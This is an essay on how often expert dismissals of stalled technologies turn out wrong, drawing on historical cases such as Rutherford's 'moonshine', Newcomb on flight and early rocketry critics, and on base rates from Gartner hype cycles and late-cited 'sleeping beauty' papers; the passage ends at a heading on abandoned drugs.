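# How often expert dismissals of stalled technologies turn out wrong

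## What counts as an expert dismissal, and when is it wrong?

An expert dismissal is a public judgement, by people with relevant expertise, that a technology is impossible, a dead end, or not worth pursuing within some stated or implied period. Experts often pass this judgement on stalled technologies, which people seriously attempted but which then stopped making visible progress or lost most of their support. A few dismissals are famous because they went badly wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, by Michael Aird, reviews the best known. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of his time, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Within ten years Enrico Fermi had a nuclear chain reaction running in Chicago. Doubts about other technologies were justified. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans describes the Bell Rocket Belt, a flying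 machine worn on the back that stayed up for 21 seconds. He writes that it was already clear in 1962 that no foreseeable development would make it useful.

Research funders have to decide how far to trust expert dismissals, as does anyone trying to predict which approaches to artificial intelligence will work. Knowing how often these dismissals turn out wrong would help, but any figure depends on exactly what the expert denied and on the rules for deciding that the expert was mistaken.

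### Four kinds of dismissal

Historians of technology use the word "failure" broadly. In *The Elephant in the Room*, the historian Jonathan Coopersmith includes weak performance, poor economics and late delivery, as well as machines that do not work at all. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, complains that historians have not always made clear what they assume when they call a technology a failure. Experts who dismiss a technology are often no clearer, and "it will never work" can mean at least four things. An imaginary product, window glass that closes its own cracks, helps to separate them.

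A physicist might claim that it is physically impossible for glass to close a crack at room temperature. One pane that heals in a laboratory refutes this, however expensive it was to make. A claim of mathematical impossibility is refuted by a flaw in the proof or a method that does what the proof ruled out. Often, though, the proof is correct but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, gives the example of protein folding, the problem of working out what shape a protein takes. A critic can correctly show that the problem is hard in the sense used by complexity theory, then wrongly conclude that nobody will ever solve it well. A method that is very nearly right on the cases people care about would disprove that conclusion without contradicting the theorem. The fair approach is to score the conclusion if the expert drew it, and otherwise to score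 only the theorem.

According to Arthur C. Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* gives the second half as "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." This covers only claims of impossibility. Even taken at face value, it gives no reason to doubt a scientist who calls something too expensive or fifty years off.

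A chemist might make the narrower claim that tiny capsules of resin will never heal the glass without clouding it. This dismisses one approach, so only clear, self-healing windows made with resin capsules would show the chemist to be wrong. Another firm's success with a different method wouldn't refute the claim about capsules.

Suppose next that an engineer says in 2030 that no building will have the glass before 2040. The engineer is wrong if the glass is installed in a building in 2039. A historian in 2100 might well call the prediction just as foolish if the first installation came in 2041, even though the engineer would have been right.

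Last, a manufacturer might grant that the glass will work but say that replacing broken panes will always be cheaper. To refute that, someone has to show that the glass saves more than it costs without a subsidy. It also matters whether a dismissal is advice to a company's investors or a prediction about the whole market. *Timing Technology*, another essay on Gwern.net, discusses Pets.com, an online pet shop that failed, and Amazon, which went on to sell thousands of varieties of dog food. An analyst who warned investors off Pets.com gave good advice, but would have been wrong to say that Americans would never buy dog food online.

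### Approach and goal

Much of the disagreement over whether an expert was wrong stems from the difference between an approach and a goal. The goal is what a technology is for, and an approach is one way of reaching it. One approach can fail while another reaches the goal. Branwen points out that a critic of the Wright brothers could have said, correctly, that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's. The same critic would have been wrong to add that human flight was centuries away. Likewise, an engineer could have had good physical reasons to say that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but that would not have predicted the future size of computers, because transistors replaced the tubes.

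A goal is much harder to dismiss than a particular approach to it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) holds that proving a technology will not happen requires showing that every possible configuration of it fails, including those nobody has imagined yet. The Rocket Belt, for example, burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would have needed nearly two tonnes, which no one can carry. This arithmetic, given by Evans, rules out the Rocket Belt but not personal flying machines that work in some other way.

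This line of thought has two limits. First, the routes to a goal sometimes all pass through the same difficult step. Branwen's example is iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique for breeding many generations of human embryos in the laboratory. It depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that, so the technique fails if that step does. A law of physics that limits the whole system, and not just one design, is an even stronger obstacle. Second, a goal with many possible routes may still go unreached for a very long time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are sceptical forecasters, list commercial hydrogen cars, flying cars and moon bases as things that experts confidently promised soon but did not get, though nobody had proved any of them impossible.

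A dismissal should be scored by what the expert dismissed, whether that was one method or the whole technology. If the chemist dismissed only resin capsules and a rival makes self-healing glass another way, the dismissal was correct. An expert who dismissed self-healing glass altogether was wrong, even if the capsules failed.

### Revived, dead or undecided

A revival happens when a stalled technology later does, in regular use, the main thing its critics said it would not do. A technology has stayed dead if, decades after the dismissal and despite real attempts since then, it still does not do what its supporters promised. The attempts are required because an idea nobody tried again has not had a second test. An undecided case is a dismissed technology that people are still pursuing, so it is too early to judge the dismissal.

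A count of revivals only approximates a count of wrong dismissals. The physicist who said glass could not heal itself is wrong once a pane heals in the laboratory, but that is not a revival until people use such glass regularly. And if a revival comes in 2060, the engineer who said "not before 2040" was right.

Undecided cases need their own category, because scorers otherwise count them as right or wrong. The technologist Richard Albright used one when he assessed 100 technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale with "Not Yet" in the middle. A forecast counted as accurate only if its average grade was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or better, and about 45% met that standard. Treating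 "Not Yet" as a miss makes sense for these forecasts because they were for a specific year. It would be a mistake for a dismissal with no date, because both critics and supporters of the technology would expect "not yet" for a while.

The horizon, the period within which a forecast is judged, can change the verdict on the same dismissal. Evans says the virtual reality headsets of the 1980s and 1990s were simply too early, and that the sensible plan was to forget about them for twenty years. A dismissal of them would have looked sound after ten years. A dismissal with no date attached can go from right to wrong but not back, because a technology that looked dead may revive, and a revival stays on the record once it has happened. A longer horizon therefore gives a higher count of revivals from the same list, so a rate means little without its horizon.

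The success rate also depends on how strictly scorers treat the date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a forecast as successful only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. An event forecast twenty years ahead was therefore a miss if it came more than six years early or late. Only 14% of the long-term forecasts in that study succeeded. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early, and their forecasts averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies scored different forecasts, so the date rule cannot explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

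Kott and Perconti's work also shows that whether a dismissal was wrong depends on how much of the promise must come true. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts of military technology from the 1990s, with partial credit allowed. The average grade was 0.76. If every forecast graded at least half true counts as a success, the figure is 0.81. If a forecast only had to point to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, the figure is 0.89. So a critic who said in 1995 that one of these systems would never be ready might be right by the first standard but wrong by the last.

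They required a system to have been tested and shown to work, to be on sale, or to be in at least experimental service. They did not require armies to have adopted it, reasoning that adoption depends on politics and markets. This standard suits claims that a technology is impossible, but it is too lenient for claims about whether one is worth the money, because adoption is a large part of the evidence on that question.

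There may be no natural cutoff for when a technology's recovery makes an earlier dismissal wrong. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examines a similar problem with "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that attract few citations for years and then a great many. Earlier researchers had set thresholds for the length of the quiet period and the size of the later burst, and had found such papers to be very rare. Ke and colleagues measured delayed recognition on a continuous scale across 22 million papers and found no gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. Technologies that recover partly, late, or in a different market probably form a similar spread.

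Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether a dismissal was wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. With the growth of the internet, that forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Muehlhauser also found that long-range forecasters seldom stated how confident they were. In 1939, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said he meant ten percent. As Aird observes, things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may not have been wrong. Most dismissals give no probability, and assigning one is a separate problem.

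### Two frequencies that are easy to confuse

To judge a newly dismissed technology, a forecaster needs to know what share of dismissed technologies later succeed. People who distrust expert pessimism often point out that experts laughed at many of today's successes. Even if this is true, it only tells us about the share of successful technologies that experts once dismissed.

The numbers in this table are invented. Assume that every dismissal was flat and undated, so that a revival shows it to be wrong.

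| | Later succeeded | Did not succeed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts dismissed it | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 50 | not needed here | not needed here |
| Total | 100 | not needed here | not needed here |

In the first column, experts had dismissed 50 of the 100 successes, or half. In the first row, 50 of the 1,000 dismissed technologies succeeded, so a dismissal is wrong 5% of the time. Both figures describe the same 50 technologies. Multiplying the first figure by the number of successes and dividing by the number of dismissals gives the second: 0.5 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. If experts had dismissed 10,000 technologies and the same 50 had succeeded, the first figure would still be half, but a dismissal would be wrong only 0.5% of the time. If they had dismissed just 100, a dismissal would be wrong half the time. Calculating how often dismissals are wrong therefore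 requires the total number of dismissals as well as the number of successes that experts had dismissed.

Undecided cases make the second figure uncertain. If 100 of the 950 are still undecided, the eventual error rate will be between 5% (if none of them revives) and 15% (if all do).

A similar pattern appears in academic publishing. The sociologist Kyle Siler and colleagues followed manuscripts submitted to leading journals. According to Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014), a blog post that quotes news coverage of the study, journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that went on to be cited most. The editors did terribly if judged only by those papers, but they had also rejected 772 manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Even if all 14 were among the 772, they would make up less than 2% of them. Counting less-cited papers as successes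 too would raise that percentage.

Sleeping beauties, papers that gain recognition late, are another rough parallel. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) searched 450,000 papers indexed in 1980 and found 60 that other researchers had rarely cited at first and then cited heavily over the following 15 years, or 1.3 in every 10,000. That is a share of all papers, including those that were popular from the start. A forecaster would want the rate among neglected papers only, which *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts at about one in a thousand. Neither rate carries over to technology, because ignoring a paper is a much weaker form of dismissal than studying a technology and giving up on it, and because both rates depend on the kind of threshold that Ke and colleagues criticise.

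Nobody has directly measured how often dismissals of technologies turn out wrong. Muehlhauser looked for sound evaluations of large, varied collections of long-range forecasts on any subject and found none without serious flaws. Holden Karnofsky reports on Cold Takes that he also searched widely for futurists' track records and found little. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that appeared after forecasters had failed to predict them, and they call this omission a profound limitation, common in the field. Even that count would not measure dismissals, since forecasters can fail to mention a technology without dismissing it. A direct measurement would have to collect dismissals as experts made them, record the goal and the horizon before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow every case, including the unremarkable ones. Lists of bad predictions start from the failures, so they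 can supply the 50 in the table but not the 950.

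## Do the famous failed predictions show that experts are usually wrong?

Writers who distrust expert pessimism tend to rely on the same few stories about flight, atomic energy and rockets. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected many of them in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds of mistake. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. Auguste Comte, for example, wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out by using the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from their light.

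These stories led Clarke to his first law, that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He also made a bolder claim, that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. That claim is hard to test, because one can explain any failure by saying that people didn't want the technology enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, offers a more careful argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He says that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who will build them. He thinks an expert who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that this feeling is the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. He adds that progress depends on what the best-informed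 people know, that most experts are not among them, and that experts judge how hard a problem is by today's tools, though their successors will have better ones. Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

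Yudkowsky argues that experts say "fifty years" both when it is true and when it is false, so hearing it tells us little about which situation we are in. He doesn't claim that it is usually wrong, and experts could repeat themselves like this and still be right most of the time. Suppose experts announce every January for sixty years that a technology will not arrive within ten years, and it arrives at the end of the sixtieth year. They were right fifty times and wrong ten times, but anyone looking for an embarrassing quotation will choose one of the last ten.

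The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes a passage in which he says that when eminent scientists denounce a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but "not to bet our lives against it". This could be good advice even if experts were right nine times out of ten.

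### Flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, wrote the best-documented dismissal of flight, which appears in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He held that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances, and that this was as certain as any physical fact could be. Newcomb wrote in the preface that the essay came mainly from *The Independent*, a New York magazine. The essay opens with the failed trial of Samuel Langley's flying machine, which dates that part to the autumn of 1903, shortly before the Wright brothers flew that December.

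Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines get harder to keep in the air as they get bigger. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. A toy that could carry a button would therefore stop flying long before it was big enough to carry a man. The law is correct, though Newcomb admitted that it applies only to machines of the same design. He also thought that a flat plane ten feet square would need a speed of up to a few hundred feet a second to hold a man up, and that the pilot could never slow down to land. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* describes the Wrights' 1901 glider, which had curved wings with about three times that area and could fly at a fraction of the speed Newcomb thought necessary.

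Newcomb left room for some great discovery, such as a way to reverse gravity, and he thought airships more promising than aeroplanes. So he dismissed only heavier-than-air machines built with known means, not flight itself. Even that narrower claim was wrong, because the Wrights used known means. But he may not count as an expert, since Clarke says he did not understand aerodynamics. Octave Chanute, an engineer who specialised in flight, was more hopeful. In 1901, when the Wrights were close to giving up, he assured them that their results were the best anyone had achieved. In The Popular Science Monthly (1904), he saw "dawnings" of two possible solutions, though the Wrights had already flown by then.

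Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, supposedly said that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists this first and dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* finds no authentic source for it. In a December 1896 letter declining an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society, Kelvin did write that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning, and that he expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. He was certainly pessimistic, but he was writing privately and didn't claim to have shown that flight was impossible.

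Wilbur Wright's famous prediction comes in three versions, all of them recollections. In a 1908 speech in Paris, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In another account, which Mississippi State University quotes, he says he predicted that it would not happen "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time has repeated that version as fact. Aird suggests that Wilbur might have invented the story, misremembered it, or been venting his frustration. Frustration seems likely, because the brothers' glider had just produced far less lift than they expected. Both brothers remembered a gloomy remark, so he probably made one, but nobody can be sure of the number. It was also a private comment at a low moment, so it isn't an expert dismissal in the sense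 used here.

Even without these two quotations, there is good evidence that most people thought flight hopeless. Wilbur recalled in a deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". The disbelief lasted for years after the first flight. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, argues that American journalists missed the story because they could not believe it, and a memoir titled *Wilbur Wright* describes a visitor to Le Mans who doubted until he watched Wilbur fly in August 1908. This supports Yudkowsky's point that outsiders can be years behind the people doing the work, but it does not show how often specialists misjudge their own field.

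### Atomic energy

In a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone who expected power from transforming "these atoms" was talking moonshine, according to the newspaper report reproduced by Today in Science History. The remark is well attested, but it is unclear how broadly he meant it. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, points out that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator. As a source of power, this was about as efficient as making antimatter in a laboratory to fuel an engine. He also had exaggerated claims to correct. A newspaper quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* had announced, on his authority, that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electrical power 160 times.

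Rutherford was right if he was dismissing only proton beams, but he was proved wrong within a decade if he meant that nobody would ever get useful power from the nucleus. Clarke supports the broader reading, saying that Rutherford often made fun of people who expected atomic power. Clarke thinks Rutherford failed to consider that someone might discover a reaction that released more energy than it took to start, which is what happened with uranium fission. But Clarke adds that harnessing fission might have taken "the better part of a century" without the pressures of war. If so, Rutherford's mistake looks as bad as it does partly because of a war that he could hardly have accounted for in a physics forecast.

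Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin has suggested that he may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that someone might release the energy before the world had learned to live in peace. Ord replies that even then the public could not trust the leading authority's confident statement. Aird accepts this only for subjects where experts have a motive to hide what they think.

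Ord also writes that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, "the very next morning". In a footnote he concedes that historians dispute the timing, and that Szilard went looking for the idea partly because Rutherford's pessimism had annoyed him. Aird thought this link made the failed forecast less surprising. A commenter replied that it made things worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that dismissing the idea would help bring it about. Aird conceded that his point might be weaker than he had thought, but he doubted that dismissals backfire like this often enough to make them misleading overall.

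Fermi's "remote possibility" of 1939 is the weakest of the standard cases, since he meant ten percent. Yudkowsky describes the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which is mathematically equivalent but sounds much more like a dismissal. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that atomic power was fifty years off, but has lost the source, so the story isn't usable as evidence.

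Commenters on Aird's essay disagreed about how much it matters that Fermi meant ten percent when he said "remote". One said it changed his view of the whole incident. Another answered that if a listener hears "remote" and stops worrying, it doesn't help them that the speaker privately meant one in ten. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, made a similar objection at the time, saying that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Knowing what Fermi meant mostly clears him as a forecaster. But the second commenter is right about anyone who has to act on what experts say in public, and the remedy is to ask the experts for a number.

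### Rockets

Clarke's best examples come from rocketry, which Aird does not discuss. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, supplies fewer than 1,500. He concluded that a shot at the Moon was "basically impossible". Clarke points out that the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket can burn many kilograms of it near the ground to send up one kilogram of cargo.

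In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell published a calculation that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for each pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity. Another astronomer, Richard Woolley, judged spaceflight "essentially impracticable" in *Nature* in 1936 and called space travel "utter bilge" twenty years later, a year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

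These men made their claims publicly and gave technical reasons, and they were badly wrong, but they were not rocket specialists. The pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had already published correct results. However, people who spend their lives on an unpopular technology mostly believe in it, so trusting only specialists would mean missing most of the dismissals, including the correct ones.

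Not all of Clarke's examples are this clear. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American scientific work during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union's long-range rocket launched Sputnik twelve years later. It is unclear whether that refutes Bush, because "many years" could mean more or less than twelve.

### Picking the cases that failed

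Aird's more serious criticism is about how these stories were chosen. Clarke admits that he enjoys saying "I told you so", and his examples are mostly of people who turned out to be wrong. Ord and Yudkowsky were also arguing for a position, and Aird guesses that they either looked for forecasts that supported it or already knew some from similar searches. This is selection bias, the error that arises when cases are included in a sample because of how they turned out. Aird also notes that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same four cases, and wonders whether clear examples are hard to find. The rocketry cases count against that suggestion, but they don't correct the selection bias.

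In a footnote, Aird asks what we should expect to see if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time, and what we should expect if they were right only 1% of the time. Someone searching for four striking mistakes would probably find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Drawing four forecasts at random and finding that all four were wrong would be much stronger evidence. The chance of that is about 96% (0.99⁴) if experts are right 1% of the time, but one in 100 million if they are right 99% of the time.

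Aird's argument works only if the pool of forecasts is large. Suppose that experts are right 99% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a searcher finds every error. A pool of 1,000 dismissals would contain about ten errors, and the chance of finding at least four would be about 99%. In a pool of 100, that chance drops to about 2%, so four errors would be strong evidence that experts are less reliable than that. Nobody knows how many dismissals there have been, but given how many inventions people have proposed since Newcomb's day, thousands seems a safer guess than a hundred. If so, Aird is right that we cannot use the famous failures to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 99% one.

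Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Aird, argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains only 100 important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might belong in the top twenty, which would make the figure 10%. Aird called this a good point. It helps someone who expects a major technology to arrive and wants to know whether there will be warning, but it is less useful for judging a dismissed project, because the 2% is a share of technologies that succeeded, not of those that experts dismissed. People can also be surprised by a technology without having dismissed it, as most were by the bomb, because governments had kept the work secret.

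Another commenter defended small samples by pointing out that someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird agreed, but the sweet has to be picked at random. Someone who always picks the heaviest learns that heavy ones exist but little about the average. The famous failures are like the heavy sweets. They prove that eminent people can be confidently and badly wrong, which is enough to support Ord's warning against betting our lives on a dismissal, but not Clarke's "very probably wrong".

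Critics may also explain the failures away. One commenter doubted that these predictions had worse flaws than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and warned that a determined critic can always find a reason not to count a failure as serious. Anyone who excuses Rutherford because of the context, or leaves out Kelvin because his letter was private, has to apply the same rules to dismissals that turned out to be right, many of which were probably just as vague or private. Studies that fix their scoring rules in advance are less prone to this problem.

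Kokotajlo suggested starting with a less biased source, a list of technological advances compiled by the research group AI Impacts. The group chose advances that broke sharply with earlier trends, and someone could check how many of them surprised experts at the time. But this list also contains only technologies that worked.

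## How often do stalled technologies recover?

A fairer list would name technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. Gartner, a technology advisory company, has published such lists since 1995. They are the closest thing to a source for a base rate, or how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of similar cases.

Gartner's "hype cycle" chart shows expectations of a new technology rising to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then dropping into a "trough of disillusionment". They are then supposed to climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use.

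In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no useful study of how old Hype Cycle charts had held up, so he did one himself. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) covers more than 200 technologies. Of those on the first chart, object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which looked almost ready in 1995, took decades longer to mature. Mullany came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted by the technology writer David Gerard. He suggests that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were.

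The Economist extended Mullany's review in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that about four in ten technologies that fall into the trough rise again, and that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle.

The second figure is a share of all the technologies, including those that never fell into the trough, so it is not a recovery rate. The two estimates are consistent if about half of the technologies fell. Forty per cent of that half is the fifth that completed the cycle, and the rest, three in ten of all the technologies, fell and did not recover. This assumes that The Economist used the same group of technologies for both estimates and counted a technology as risen only if it finished the cycle.

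Some academic work is more favourable to Gartner. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites an analysis of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through every stage before they are widely accepted. That analysis, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), used Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. Ten years is too short to support the claim. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Mark Raskino, who co-wrote Gartner's book on the subject, says that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years. A technology that entered the charts in 2012 would have been followed for about five years, half the length of the shortest cycle.

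Researchers who tested the cycle against other data were more critical. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) followed 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities. For three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), it compared Gartner's placings with counts of news articles and online searches. It strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested adding an underlying mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. If Gartner's placings are unreliable, any rate calculated from them is unreliable too.

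### How far to trust the 40%

The biggest problem is that the trough reflects market sentiment. Gartner places a technology on the cycle partly by looking at stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times. A technology can therefore fall into the trough without any expert having said that it won't work. Few experts would call generative AI stalled, but an analyst in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* describes it as past its peak, while also saying that heavy investment is moving AI through the cycle unusually fast.

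The 40% figure is probably too high for technologies that experts have dismissed. A technology can presumably recover more easily from unpopularity than from a technical objection that experts have thought through. Gartner also charts only technologies that have already caught the attention of businesses, and many dismissed technologies never got that far. On the other hand, some of Gartner's entries were little more than fashionable phrases, whereas someone has by definition made a serious attempt at a stalled technology.

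The standard for recovery is also loose, which again makes the figure too high. Rising expectations count as recovery, but they are a weaker test than a revival and can fall again. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that Gartner placed cloud AI services, which let companies rent AI over the internet, on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 and back in the trough a year later. Gartner attributed the fall to the number of new generative AI services on the market and to problems with capacity, reliability and costs, and said that these might only be growing pains. Cloud AI services would therefore have counted as a recovery in 2023 but not in 2024, though companies were using them in both years.

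Gerard traces part of this looseness to the chart's origin. Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted it from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation becomes useful. Fosdick's graph had a separate line for how well the technology actually worked. Gartner's has only one line. Gerard agreed with a reader of his blog that this line shows publicity for every technology before the bottom of the trough and the progress of the surviving technologies afterwards. He also objects that Fosdick never assumed a technology would recover, and that people invoke the cycle when their technology is in the trough and they have no evidence that it will recover. Gartner has since added a label for innovations that will become "obsolete before plateau".

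Gartner also renames and drops entries, which can push the estimate either way. Gartner (2024) lists three entries it removed from that year's AI chart. It folded "operational AI systems" into another entry, judged data labelling more relevant to a different chart, and dropped AI teaching kits for "lack of hype". Counting all three as dead makes recovery look rarer than it is, while leaving all three out may omit a real failure and make recovery look more common. Successes can also go missing. Gerard notes that the smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever being at the peak.

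Suppose a researcher counts 100 technologies in the trough and finds that 40 recovered, a rate of 40%. If ten of the 60 apparent failures had recovered under new names, the true rate would be 50%. If the researcher had instead missed 20 failures because Gartner deleted them early, the true rate would be 40 in 120, or 33%.

The 40% is too low because some technologies were followed too briefly to see whether they would recover. The charts go back only to 1995, and a technology that fell into the trough in 2018 had only six years to recover before The Economist made its estimate. Customer relationship management, the practice of keeping track of customers and the software for doing it, took about 20 years to become normal in business, according to Raskino.

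A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Assume that technologies fall into the trough at a steady rate for thirty years, that 60% of them eventually recover, and that the recoveries are spread evenly over the twenty years after each fall. At the end of the thirty years, those that fell in the first ten have had at least twenty years to recover, and 60% have done so. Those that fell in the last twenty have had ten years on average, and only 30% have recovered. The overall recovery rate at that point is 40%. So if The Economist counted every technology still in the trough as a failure, its figure could be compatible with a much higher eventual rate. These assumptions are only illustrative, and nobody knows how recoveries are spread over time.

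Most of the entries are commercial information technology, which had an unusual advantage because computers kept getting cheaper. Software that was too slow or expensive in one decade could become practical in the next without anyone improving the idea. Batteries and reactors benefit much less from cheaper computers. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high for technology in general, though this is less of a concern for anything that runs on computers.

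Together, these flaws suggest that fewer than 40% of technologies dismissed by experts recover within ten or twenty years. Over fifty years, the extra time might offset the other flaws. That is a judgement about which errors are larger, because none of the data measures them.

Whole fields may recover more often than single products. Schmoch and Thielmann (2012) describe a "double boom" in technologies that depend heavily on science: a field grows, stagnates and then grows steeply again. They interpreted a slight fall in nanotechnology patents, after many years of rapid growth, as a pause before a second boom, and expected the pause to be short because of strong demand and public funding. A field contains many approaches, so it can boom again even if most of the approaches from its first boom never recover. A field's recovery rate therefore overstates the chance that one of those approaches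 will recover.

### Sleeping beauties

Citation records avoid some of Gartner's problems because they include forgotten papers and go back much further. Besides their 22 million papers from science as a whole, Ke and colleagues used 384,649 from American Physical Society journals.

They gave each paper a score called the beauty coefficient. They plotted the paper's yearly citations and drew a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year along the line, they divided the gap between the line and the paper's actual citations by those citations, or by one if there were none, then added up the results. A paper whose yearly citations rise at a steady pace stays on the line and scores zero. A paper with no citations for ten years and 100 in the next falls below the line by 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and scores 450. Long neglect and a high peak both raise the score.

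Because the scores form a continuous range, the number of sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff a researcher chooses. Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, set thresholds for how long a paper slept, how few citations it received in that time, and how many it gained in the four years after waking. About 0.01% of the papers published in a given year met all three. Works in Progress' *From the vault* calls these thresholds somewhat arbitrary and says later studies pointed to higher rates. The closest match to a recovery rate is still the figure of one in a thousand neglected papers.

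The delay can be far longer than Gartner's charts could capture. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, one of the highest-scoring papers, was not widely cited until 1994. But such cases are very rare. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he guessed a paper with no citations after ten years would never have any.

Most of the difference between the one-in-a-thousand rate for neglected papers and the 40% rate for technologies in Gartner's trough probably comes from how cases get into each sample. A paper can count as neglected without anyone ever having wanted it, whereas a technology reaches the trough only after many people have been excited about it. People have at least made serious attempts at stalled technologies in general, so these should recover far more often than neglected papers do. They should recover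 less often than Gartner's entries, but it is harder to say how much less.

### Abandoned drugs

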